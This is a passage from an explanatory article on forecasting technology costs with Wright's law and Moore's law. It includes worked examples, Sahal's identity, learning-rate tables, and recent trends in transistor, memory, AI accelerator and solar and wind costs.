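| 3 | 300 | $70 | 0.405 | -0.158 | -0.0642 | 0.1644 |
| 4 | 600 | $55 | 0.693 | -0.241 | -0.1672 | 0.4805 |
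| 5 | 900 | $54 | 0.405 | -0.018 | -0.0074 | 0.1644 |

The estimate of b is the sum of the X × Y column divided by the sum of the X × X column, without the minus sign. This is 0.3764/1.2898, or 0.292, which is a learning rate of 18.3%. This estimate is the slope of the best line through the yearly changes, forced through zero because under Wright's law a year without production should not lower the cost. Years in which cumulative production grew more have more weight, and years 2 and 4 together have about three-quarters of the total.

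Suppose the factory expects to make 900 units in year 6, which would double cumulative production to 1,800. The forecast cost is the last cost, $54, multiplied by 0.817, or about $44.11.

Fitting levels to the same series gives almost the same exponent, 0.299, but a forecast of $41.81. The difference comes mostly from year 5, when the cost hardly fell. The fitted cost for that year is $51.43, which is $2.57 below the actual cost. Someone who forecasts from the line assumes that this gap will disappear within a year, whereas someone who forecasts from the last point assumes that it will persist.

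The two methods therefore make different assumptions about random shocks. When analysts fit levels, they usually treat each year's shock as temporary, so the cost stays close to the line. In the model of yearly changes, shocks accumulate, and the cost can move permanently away from its old line.

Nagy and colleagues had fitted levels in their 2013 comparison. Lafond and colleagues fitted changes instead, partly because they found it more reasonable to link progress to the growth of experience than to its total. They also worried about spurious regression, in which two series seem closely related only because both have a trend. The levels fit showed a standard warning sign of this for about half of their products. It also generally left more variation unexplained than the changes fit, and further tests mostly found no sign that costs return to a fixed line.

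They didn't consider these tests rigorous, because most of the series were short. They also conceded that using changes is not a good cure for spurious regression in their data, since cumulative production grows so smoothly. But they also wanted one model for every product, with errors they could calculate, that they could fit to as few as five yearly changes. Other forecasters have since adopted the model. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* uses it for solar modules, including a term that carries 19% of one year's shock into the next.

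### When the production forecast is wrong

If cumulative production is k times the forecast, the cost will be k^(-b) times the forecast cost. At a 20% learning rate, a 10% shortfall in cumulative production makes the cost about 3% higher, and a 50% shortfall makes it 25% higher. The cost error is smaller than the production error whenever b is below 1, but it would be larger for milk, which has an exponent of 2.59.

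Past production further reduces the error in the cost forecast. If the factory in the invented series makes only 300 units in year 6 instead of 900, its output is a third of the forecast, but its cumulative production is 1,200 units, two-thirds of the forecast. The cost is then about $49.65 instead of $44.11, or 13% higher.

Errors in the forecast growth rate of production compound, so they affect the cost forecast more over longer periods. If a forecaster expects cumulative production to grow by 30% a year for 20 years but it grows by only 20%, the total will be about a fifth of the forecast. At a 20% learning rate, the cost will be 67% higher than expected.

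Tests of Wright's law often leave out the error in forecasting production. When Lafond and colleagues made forecasts from past dates, they used the production that actually followed, not a prediction of it. This fairly tests the link between production and cost, but it makes Wright's law look more accurate than it would be for someone who also has to predict production.

Solar power shows how much the production forecast can affect the cost forecast. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* gives a median cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if installed capacity keeps growing at its present rate. That growth can't continue until 2050, because solar and wind would be supplying all of the world's useful energy by about 2036. With more plausible growth, Wright's law gives $12 to $15, or 50 to 90% more. The study still describes this difference as small compared with the uncertainty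 in the forecasts.

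## How does Moore's law turn a date into a cost forecast?

A forecaster who uses Moore's law needs the latest unit cost (c1), the annual rate of decline (m) and the number of years ahead (n). The forecast cost is

c2 = c1 e^(-mn)

The quickest way to estimate the rate m from past costs is to divide the first cost by the last, take the natural logarithm, and divide that by the number of years between them. If a product cost $200 in 2016 and $70 in 2026, after adjusting for inflation, the ratio is 2.857, its logarithm is 1.05, and m is 0.105. The cost therefore falls by 1 - e^(-m), or 10%, each year and halves every 0.693/m years, or 6.6 years. The forecast is about $41 for 2031 and $24.50 for 2036, since the cost falls to 35% of its earlier level every ten years.

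Averaging the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost gives the right rate. If a cost falls by 50% one year and rises by 50% the next, it ends at 75% of where it began, which is an average fall of about 13% a year. Averaging the two percentages would wrongly give a change of zero.

Farmer and Lafond estimate an m of 0.50 for the transistor from 38 years of data. At that rate, the cost falls by 39% a year, not 50%. It halves every 1.4 years and drops to 1/148 of its starting value after ten years. The table compares the invented product with their estimates for three kinds of computer hardware, including DRAM, a computer's working memory.

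| Product | m | Fall per year | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold | Cost left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented product | 0.105 | 10% | 6.6 years | 21.9 years | 35% |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 36% | 1.5 years | 5.1 years | 1.1% |
| Transistor | 0.50 | 39% | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 0.7% |
| Hard disk drive | 0.58 | 44% | 1.2 years | 4.0 years | 0.3% |

The same percentage error in m produces a larger forecast error when costs fall faster. If the true m is a fifth lower than the estimate, the invented product's cost after ten years will be 23% above the forecast, and the transistor's will be 2.7 times the forecast.

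Writers on computing usually quote growth in performance per dollar, which sounds faster than the matching fall in cost. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the cost of a given amount falls by 33%, since 1/1.49 is 0.67. Doubling and halving times avoid this mismatch because they are equal, so a two-year doubling time for performance per dollar means the cost of computing halves every two years.

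### Starting from the line or from the latest cost

As with Wright's law, a forecaster can start from a fitted trend line or from the latest cost. The second method, called a random walk with drift, subtracts m from the logarithm of the latest cost for each year ahead.

Suppose the invented product followed its line exactly until 2025 and then jumped to $87.50 in 2026, a quarter above the expected $70.

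| | Trend line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of m | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| Starting cost in 2026 | $75.15 | $87.50 |
| Forecast for 2027 | $68.35 | $80.56 |
| Forecast for 2036 | $29.11 | $38.28 |

The forecast drop in cost in a single year is 22% with the trend line and 8% with the random walk. The jump raises the random-walk forecast in two ways, by raising the starting cost and by lowering m, which depends only on the first and last costs in the record. The gap between the two forecasts therefore grows from 16% in 2026 to nearly a third in 2036.

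Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to the cost of electricity from home solar systems between 1977 and 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years of the series, partly because materials had become more expensive, so the line lay well below the latest cost and the forecast dropped sharply in its first year. They accepted the drop because industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. Farmer and Lafond instead started their solar forecast from the latest module price, $0.82 a watt in 2013. With an m of 0.10, that gives about $0.15 a watt in 2030. This is a median forecast, so the price is as likely to end up above it as below.

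Nagy and colleagues kept the trend line partly because it produced more stable errors. Farmer and Lafond, using similar data, found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for forecasts a few years ahead. Their forecast errors also shrank as they lengthened the record behind each estimate from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest they considered practical for most of their products.

### From more transistors to cheaper ones

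Moore's original observation was about the number of components on a chip, which has to be converted into a cost. Manufacturers process a whole silicon wafer, then cut it into chips, so the cost per transistor is the cost of the processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If engineers fit twice as many transistors into the same area, while the wafer costs the same and the same share of chips works, each transistor costs half as much. Doubling the density every two years therefore gives an m of 0.35, or a cost decline of 29% a year. The recorded rate is 0.50, so manufacturers must have raised density faster, got more working silicon for their money, or both.

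The number of transistors on a chip can also grow without the transistors getting cheaper. Part of the growth that Moore recorded came from larger chips. A chip with twice the area holds twice as many transistors, but it also takes up twice as much of the wafer and is more likely to contain a fault.

The price of computation is a third series, which depends on what transistors do as well as what they cost. Farmer and Lafond point out that smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so a dollar's worth of them did more work. Better chip design also increases the computation a dollar buys, while a seller who raises its profit margin pushes the price of computation up without changing the cost of a transistor. For decades all three series improved together, so it made little difference that people used "Moore's law" loosely for any of them.

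### The long record of computing

Computation has the longest record. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he estimated that performance improved only perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55% a year, or about 400 billion-fold in total.

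No single exponential fits a history like that. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century, and rejected a constant exponential rate in all six. They found the data compatible with faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. But failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't establish it, and a single jump in the rate, such as the one Nordhaus found around the Second World War, would also make a constant rate fit badly. Farmer and Lafond concluded that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

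The acceleration did not continue. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

Comparisons of such rates often mix up speed and price. A table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, includes an older estimate that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors doubled every 2.32 years, which means the cost of a given level of performance fell by 26% a year. The table also includes "Huang's law", a doubling every 1.08 years, but that describes the speed of graphics chips, regardless of price. A forecaster who mistook it for a price trend would expect costs to fall by 47% a year.

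### Transistors have stopped getting cheaper at the newest nodes

Only one of the costs that made Moore's law famous, the price of computation, was still falling at close to its old rate in the latest data. The cost per transistor has stopped falling in the newest manufacturing processes, and memory has become much more expensive.

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips for other firms, calls its 5-nanometre node N5 and its 1.6-nanometre node A16. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip costs about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16. He says cost per transistor had been nearly flat for several generations before it began to rise.

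Part of the reason is that factories have become more expensive. Equipment to process 50,000 wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion at N5 and costs an estimated $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Manufacturers used to reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment from one node to the next, but new transistor designs have made much of it obsolete. A larger share of very large chips also turn out faulty. Bajarin's figures come from a proprietary model. He puts the A16 cost anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens, and is more confident about the direction of costs than their level.

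Wafer prices support the same conclusion, although press reports disagree about them. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports that a wafer cost under $5,000 to make ten years earlier, while an N2 wafer costs around $30,000 and TSMC is considering up to $45,000 for A16. A rise from $5,000 to $30,000 in ten years means transistor density had to grow sixfold, or nearly 20% a year, just to keep the cost per transistor level. HWCooling adds that new nodes no longer increase density as much as older ones did.

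For the step from 3 to 2 nanometres, reports disagree on how much wafer prices rise. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, gives an increase of about 66% and cites an analysis in which cost per transistor hasn't fallen for over a decade. Design & Reuse, an industry site, puts the increase at more than 50% and calls this the first major node at which cost per transistor will rise. But PhoneArena passed on a later report of only 10 to 20%, or $22,000 to $24,000 a wafer. To keep cost per transistor from rising, TSMC would need to increase density by just over 10% at the lowest of these estimates and by 66% at the highest. Even a 10% rise in wafer prices doesn't bring back the old trend, because a 29% yearly fall in cost per transistor would then require density to grow by more than 120% over a two-year node. Customers can't simply wait for older nodes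 to get cheaper either, since PhoneArena also reported single-digit price increases for nodes from 3 to 7 nanometres.

### Memory prices have gone up

The cost of DRAM fell by 36% a year, one of the steepest declines on record. But in October 2026, a basic DRAM chip for laptops cost $27.50, its nineteenth monthly record high in a row and more than double the price a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). The chip had not changed, but the three companies that make almost all advanced memory had begun to favour buyers who wanted it for AI.

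The contract prices that large customers pay for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which forecasts a further rise of about 20% in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a lower DRAM forecast of 10 to 15% from the market researcher TrendForce, which also expects a rise of 15 to 20% for NAND flash, the memory that stores files when the power is off. Under either forecast, DRAM contract prices will have nearly tripled in nine months.

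Industry sales figures show that little of this has to do with the quantity produced. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments were only about 4% higher. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold. This isn't a pure price index, because some of the increase may come from a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory. But the increase clearly reflects scarcity far more than any change in the cost of making memory.

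Neither starting point gives a good forecast after a shock this large. A forecaster who still used a line drawn through the price in the third quarter of 2025, falling at the old rate, would expect revenue per unit to drop by 91% between the third quarter of 2026 and the same quarter of 2027. A random walk with the same m starts from the high price and gives a fall of 36%. TrendForce expects prices to rise in each of those quarters or, at best, to level off in the last one. Its ranges, listed in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compound to an increase of 19 to 43%. If prices did start falling at 36% a year, they would take more than three years to return to their late-2025 level.

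### Computing per dollar is still improving

Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, by dividing the combined performance of those sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore fell by 33% a year (m = 0.40), halving every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36 to 66%, which corresponds to a yearly fall in cost of 26 to 40%.

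The fall came in spurts. Performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the market leader. Older chips barely got cheaper. Epoch AI's price for the H100, Nvidia's previous main accelerator, fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation. Nearly all the progress came from replacing one generation with the next, so a forecast for a particular year depends heavily on when new chips arrive.

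Twelve quarters with one big step in them are weak evidence for an exponential, and the estimate of m depends on the method. Epoch AI's fitted trend line gives growth of 49% a year, but using only the first and last quarters gives about 40%, because the first quarter lay well above the line. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which is close to 49% a year over nine years. The comparison also shows how computation can keep getting cheaper even if transistors don't, as long as each new chip gains more in performance than in price.

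These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads often run slower. Epoch AI adjusts for precision, so a chip that does twice as many calculations with half as many bits doesn't count as faster. The prices are less comparable, because Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay manufacturers for the accelerators they design themselves, whereas an Nvidia chip's price includes Nvidia's profit. Part of the apparent advantage of Google's chips comes from this difference.

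Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives 49% a year, but its sales data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. The figure also covers only the accelerator card or module, not the rest of the server. That omission is getting more serious, since TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

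Rental prices, which are more recent, rose for at least part of 2026. An hour on an H100 cost $3.28 in early September, 22% more than a month before (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). Rents for a four-year-old chip would normally be falling, but companies that couldn't get enough of the newest accelerators were renting old ones. By mid-October, an index based on transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The gap between those two measures of the same month's price is equal to more than seven months of decline at Epoch AI's rate.

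## Why do the two laws usually give the same forecast?

Wright's law and Moore's law give almost the same forecast for solar modules. Lafond and colleagues' estimate of the Wright exponent implies that the logarithm of cost will fall by 0.1209 a year if cumulative production keeps growing at its past average rate. Their estimate from Moore's law, which uses no production data, is 0.1213 a year.

Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reports that Nagy and colleagues found the two laws' forecasts so similar that they suspected a link, which was the equivalence that the political scientist Devendra Sahal had shown in 1979.

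### Sahal's identity

Suppose that cost falls exponentially with time, as in Moore's law, and that cumulative production grows exponentially:

c = c0 e^(-mt)

x = x0 e^(gt)

Here x0 is cumulative production on the starting date, and g is its growth rate, the yearly rise in its natural logarithm. Because x grows steadily, anyone who knows x can work out the date:

t = (1/g) ln(x/x0)

Putting this into the first equation removes time:

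c = c0 (x/x0)^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent of

b = m/g

For example, if cost falls by 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years, cost falls by 27% per doubling. Conversely, if Wright's law holds and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, cost falls exponentially at the rate m = bg.

The algebra doesn't require production to cause the fall in cost, and it works for any quantity that grows exponentially. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) tested the identity in 28 areas of technology, using performance instead of cost and patents as the main measure of effort. For integrated circuits, they also used production and revenue as measures of effort. The identity was quite accurate wherever the two exponentials and the power law all fitted the data well.

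In an earlier version, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) reported that the identity gave poor estimates where patent counts did not grow exponentially, although performance in those areas still followed Moore's law. They took this as a sign that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design in one factory. But they measured experience by patents rather than cumulative production, so the result is only indirect evidence against Wright's law.

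### Testing the identity on costs

Nagy and colleagues estimated m, g and b separately for each of 62 technologies and found that b was close to m/g. Lafond and colleagues used yearly changes and got the same result for 51 products. The table shows four of those products. The last column gives the standard deviation of the yearly growth in cumulative production, a measure of how irregular that growth was.

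| Product | m | g | m/g | Fitted b | Standard deviation of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.133 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.122 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.633 |
| Danish wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.337 |

The match is much worse for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew very irregularly. For laser diodes, m/g implies a learning rate of 22%, but the fitted exponent implies 17%.

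The mismatch between b and m/g appears when growth is irregular and costs don't fall in proportion to it. If costs followed Wright's law exactly, a year with three times the usual growth would bring three times the usual fall in log cost, and b would still equal m/g. Suppose instead that the logarithm of cumulative production rises by 0.1 in one year and 0.9 in the next, while log cost falls by 0.15 in both. Then m is 0.15, g is 0.5 and m/g is 0.30. The method that Lafond and colleagues use gives more weight to the boom year, when cost fell little relative to the growth in cumulative production, so the fitted exponent is only 0.18.

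If yearly falls in cost had nothing to do with that year's growth in production, the fitted exponent would be about

b = (m/g) / (1 + s²/g²)

where s is the standard deviation in the last column. This gives 0.22 for laser diodes and 0.06 for wind turbines. The fitted values of 0.27 and 0.07 are slightly higher, so costs fell a little faster in years of rapid growth, but far less than Wright's law requires. With only 11 yearly changes for laser diodes and 18 for wind turbines, this could easily be chance. For solar modules the formula gives 0.32, and the fitted value is 0.38, as Wright's law requires. Even there, cheaper modules may have caused some of the extra production.

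When production grows steadily, by contrast, b has to be close to m/g, because the method divides each year's fall in cost by nearly the same yearly growth. A good match for such a product confirms that its production grew steadily, but is not evidence that production brought the cost down.

### Why cumulative production grows so smoothly

Annual production is often erratic, but cumulative production grows much more smoothly. The table shows a hypothetical product whose makers had produced 500 units by the end of year 0, including 100 that year.

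| Year | Units made that year | Change | Cumulative production | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 500 | |
| 1 | 160 | +60% | 660 | +32% |
| 2 | 130 | -19% | 790 | +20% |
| 3 | 220 | +69% | 1,010 | +28% |
| 4 | 200 | -9% | 1,210 | +20% |
| 5 | 305 | +53% | 1,515 | +25% |

Output fell in two of the five years, but cumulative production grew by 20 to 32% every year. A forecaster who assumed steady growth of 25% a year would have expected 1,526 units by year 5, less than 1% above the actual total.

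When shocks to production are small, this year's growth in cumulative production is roughly a weighted average of last year's growth in cumulative production, with weight e^(-g), and this year's growth in annual production, with weight 1 - e^(-g). At the growth rate of solar module production, the weights are 73% and 27%. A sudden surge in the growth of annual production therefore adds about a quarter of its size to growth in cumulative production in the first year, and the effect then fades.

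Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for the amount of smoothing:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in annual production × tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is always below 1, and for small values tanh(g/2) is close to g/2. When g is 0.10, the variance of growth in total production is 5% of the variance of growth in annual production, and the standard deviation, its square root, is 22% as large. Swings of 10 percentage points in the growth of annual production therefore become about 2 points in the growth of the total. The smoothing is strongest for products whose production grows slowly, because one year's output is then a small part of everything made so far.

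The formula is an approximation. *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production* (Zadourian and Klümper, 2017) derives it in a second way and compares it with exact numerical results. The formula matched those results when shocks to production were small, but it underestimated the volatility of cumulative production for medium-sized shocks and overestimated it for large ones.

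Lafond and colleagues found that the formula worked fairly well across their products, but its values are too low for all four products in the earlier table. For solar modules, the growth of annual production has a standard deviation of 0.202. From this, the formula predicts 0.080 for cumulative production, but the actual figure is 0.133. This is probably because the formula treats each year's shock as independent of the last. Real production often has several fast or slow years in a row, and adding up production does little to smooth out a boom that lasts for years.

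The data are also smooth partly because Lafond and colleagues corrected for missing early production, which gives slow-growing products a very large starting total. For milk, the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production rounds to 0.000.

### When the forecasts part

The laws give different forecasts when cumulative production stops growing at its old rate. The table starts from the solar module estimates (m = 0.121, b = 0.38 and g = 0.318, or 37% a year) and shows the share of today's cost that would remain after ten years.

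| Next ten years | Cumulative production, as a multiple of today's | Cost left, Wright's law | Cost left, Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues as before | 24 | 30% | 30% |
| Growth rate of cumulative production halves | 4.9 | 55% | 30% |
| Annual production stays flat | 3.7 | 61% | 30% |
| Annual production grows by 60% a year | 80 | 19% | 30% |

If annual production stays flat, the cost under Wright's law is about twice that under Moore's law by the tenth year. The yearly fall in cost under Wright's law shrinks from 9% in the first year to 3% in the last.

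The 61% figure depends on when a year's output starts to count as experience. The table includes the current year's output in cumulative production, as Nagy and colleagues do. If production has been growing at 37% a year, the latest year makes up 27% of that total. Lafond and colleagues count each year's output only from the following year, so the starting total is smaller. Ten years of flat production then multiply it by 4.7 instead of 3.7, and 55% of the cost remains. Because Lafond and colleagues estimated the exponent of 0.38 this way, 55% is the more consistent figure.

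The last row is a version of a case from Nagy and colleagues in which solar module production suddenly starts to grow faster. The two forecasts diverge slowly because cumulative production is slow to respond. After one year of 60% growth, Wright's law puts the cost at 87% of its starting level and Moore's law puts it at 89%.

Smaller changes in growth have little effect on the forecast. If g averaged 0.30 over the ten years instead of 0.318, the forecast from Wright's law would be only 7% above the one from Moore's law. Booms and slumps that cancel out don't change the forecast for the final year, because Wright's law uses only the total produced by then.

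Even a large difference between the forecasts can be hard to detect in the costs of one product. The yearly shocks to the log cost of solar modules have a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the shocks accumulate, as they do in a random walk, their combined standard deviation after ten years is about 0.48. With flat production, the two forecasts of log cost differ by 0.71, or about one and a half standard deviations. A decade of flat production would therefore provide some evidence for one law over the other, but not conclusive evidence.

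### One cost history with several explanations

Costs might fall partly because of production and partly because of an exogenous trend, a decline that happens over time regardless of how much of the product is made. If cumulative production has grown steadily, no analysis of past costs can separate the two effects. For solar modules, any combination of the Wright's law exponent and the exogenous trend would fit a steady history equally well if 0.318 times the exponent, plus the trend, is about 0.121. Three such combinations give very different forecasts if the growth of cumulative production then halves.

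| Wright exponent | Exogenous trend per year | Yearly fall in log cost at past growth | Cost left after ten years if growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.121 | 55% |
| 0.19 | 0.061 | 0.121 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 30% |

Real growth is never perfectly steady, so a statistical program will still produce separate estimates for the effects of time and experience. But Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that such estimates have very large standard errors and can change greatly with small changes to the model. They cite a study by Levitt and colleagues of defects at a car plant, where time and experience had effects of opposite sign in weekly data but not in the larger set of daily data. Nagy and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that combined the two laws. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they left it out of their main comparison.

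Adding more products helps tell the laws apart only if their production grew unevenly, and the usual data sets contain few such products. Nagy and colleagues said they had too few cases of non-exponential production to do this. Lafond and colleagues kept only products whose output had grown over the period. They dropped electric ranges, which had zero production growth, because their correction for missing early output requires growth.

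To tell the two laws apart, researchers need products whose output rose and fell sharply, preferably for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production in the Second World War is one such case. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that production, cumulative production and time were only weakly correlated there.

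## How fast do costs fall in different industries?

In the Performance Curve Database, a public collection of cost records, the typical product got about 7% cheaper each year. Hard disk drives got 45% cheaper each year, while carbon black, the sooty powder that strengthens tyres, got only about 1% cheaper.

Béla Nagy and collaborators built the database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, from published papers and personal communications. Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from it, as did Lafond and colleagues. The table gives 15 examples. Its learning rates include the correction for output before the records begin, which is why the rate for milk is so high.

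| Industry | Product | Fall in cost per year | Learning rate | Years of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Hard disk drives | 45% | 47% | 19 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Computing | Transistors | 39% | 44% | 38 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Computing | DRAM | 36% | 38% | 37 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Genomics | DNA sequencing | 57% | No production data | 13 | Farmer and Lafond |
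| Energy | Solar modules | 11% | 23% | 41 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Energy | Geothermal electricity | 5% | 47% | 26 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Energy | Danish wind turbines | 4% | 5% | 19 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Chemicals | Polyester fibre | 11% | 28% | 13 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Chemicals | PVC | 6% | 25% | 22 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Chemicals | Polystyrene | 6% | 11% | 25 | Lafond and colleagues |
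| Chemicals | Primary aluminium | 2% | 13% | 39 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Consumer goods | Black-and-white televisions | 6% | 23% | 21 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Consumer goods | Electric ranges | 2% | Production did not grow | 22 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Food | Japanese beer | 4% | 15% | 17 | Lafond and colleagues |
| Food | American milk | 2% | 83% | 78 | Lafond and colleagues |

Costs fell far faster for computing hardware and DNA sequencing than for anything else. Apart from these and laser diodes, solar modules and polyester fibre got cheaper fastest, at 11% a year.

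The annual rate of decline was 0.498 for transistors and 0.060 for ethylene, the raw material of many plastics, so the logarithm of cost fell about eight times as fast for transistors. Faster growth in production accounts for most of this difference. By Sahal's identity, which holds whether or not production lowers cost, the factor of eight is the product of an exponent 1.6 times as high and cumulative production that grew about five times as fast. Hard disks and geothermal electricity show the effect of production growth more clearly, because both have a learning rate of 47%. Cumulative production doubled every 14 months for hard disks and every 13 years for geothermal electricity.

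Some of these rates are also poorly known. More than 20 of the 51 series cover fewer than 15 years. Methanol got about 8% cheaper a year over 16 years, but its cost fluctuated so much that the data fit an annual decline of anywhere from 1% to 14%.

### Is 20% a typical learning rate?

Forecasters often assume a learning rate of 20% for a product with no record of its own. Wright's labour curve had that slope, and an early survey seemed to support it. Dutton and Thomas (1984), in *Treating Progress Functions as a Managerial Opportunity*, collected 108 progress ratios from 22 field studies of manufacturing. The most common value was 81 or 82%, a learning rate of 18 or 19%. But the learning rates ranged from 45% to minus 8%, so in at least one case cost rose as production accumulated.

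Lafond and colleagues estimated much higher learning rates. Of the 51 products in their data, 40 have rates above 20%, and about a third have rates above 40%. The median is 34%. Taken at face value, these estimates would make 20% a cautious assumption.

The overall learning rate for the 51 products is probably not a good guide to a new product that is growing fast, because the highest rates belong mostly to products that grew slowly. Only 13 of the 51 had cumulative production that grew by more than 20% a year, and their median learning rate is 23%. The gap may come from the correction for early output, which is small for these 13 products and large for the slow growers. It may also come from an exogenous trend, meaning a fall in costs over time that doesn't depend on production, which would make the fall per doubling look large for a product with few doublings. In either case, 23% is the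 better guide to a fast-growing new product, though a median of 13 products is imprecise.

Estimated learning rates can differ even for a single product. Low-density polyethylene, the plastic in carrier bags, appears twice among the 51 products. One series covers 15 years and gives a learning rate of 35%, and the other covers 16 years and gives 24%. After five doublings of cumulative production, the cost would fall to 12% of its original level at the first rate and 25% at the second.

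Studies of energy technologies disagree at least as much. *A review of learning rates for electricity supply technologies* (Rubin and colleagues, 2015) found published rates from 10 to 47% for solar panels, with a mean of 23%, and from minus 11% to 32% for onshore wind, with a mean of 12%. The studies covered different years and regions, and some used prices while others used costs.

### Solar and wind power since 2010

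The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) publishes the average cost of newly built power plants each year. The figures in the table come from its report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) and are in 2025 dollars. Installed cost is the cost of building the plant. The cost of electricity also includes financing and maintenance, with the total spread over all the electricity the plant generates in its lifetime.

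| Technology | Installed cost per kilowatt, 2010 | 2025 | Fall per year | Electricity cost per megawatt-hour, 2010 | 2025 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar farms | $5,399 | $667 | 13% | $408 | $44 | 14% |
| Onshore wind | $2,381 | $976 | 6% | $114 | $33 | 8% |
| Offshore wind | $5,653 | $2,931 | 4% | $208 | $78 | 6% |

The cost of wind electricity fell faster than the cost of building wind farms, partly because new onshore farms now produce 36% of their theoretical maximum output, up from 27% in 2010. In 2025, building a solar farm cost 6% less than the year before, but solar electricity cost about the same because financing became more expensive in China and new farms produced slightly less for their size.

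Dardour and colleagues estimate global learning rates of 34% for the installed cost of solar farms and 25% for onshore wind. The wind figure is five times the rate for Danish turbines in the older data. It is also based on fewer than three doublings of capacity, since the world's onshore wind capacity in 2025 was only 6.7 times its 2010 level.

The global average cost of wind also depends heavily on where developers build. China installed 113 of the 150 gigawatts of onshore wind added worldwide in 2025, at an average of $789 a kilowatt, compared with $1,725 in Europe. Between 2015 and 2025, installed costs fell by 51% both in China and globally, but by only 29% in Europe and 25% in the United States. Some of the global decline therefore came from China's growing share of construction, and a European developer who applied the 25% learning rate would probably overestimate how fast costs will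 fall. Solar costs fell more evenly over the same period, by 68% in China, 62% in the United States and 54% in Europe.

Regional learning rates for solar range from 15% in Brazil and 22% in China to 49% in Europe, even though costs fell faster in China than in Europe. This is probably because Europe had already built a lot of solar by 2010. Its capacity has doubled fewer times since then, but its developers have bought the same ever cheaper modules as everyone else, and much of the learning reflected in Europe's rate happened in Chinese factories.

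A high learning rate does not guarantee a cheap product. Dardour and colleagues give a rate of 37% for concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid that drives a turbine. That is slightly above their rate for solar panels. But the world has built only 8.4 gigawatts of concentrated solar power, compared with nearly 2,400 gigawatts of panels, and its electricity costs $115 a megawatt-hour.

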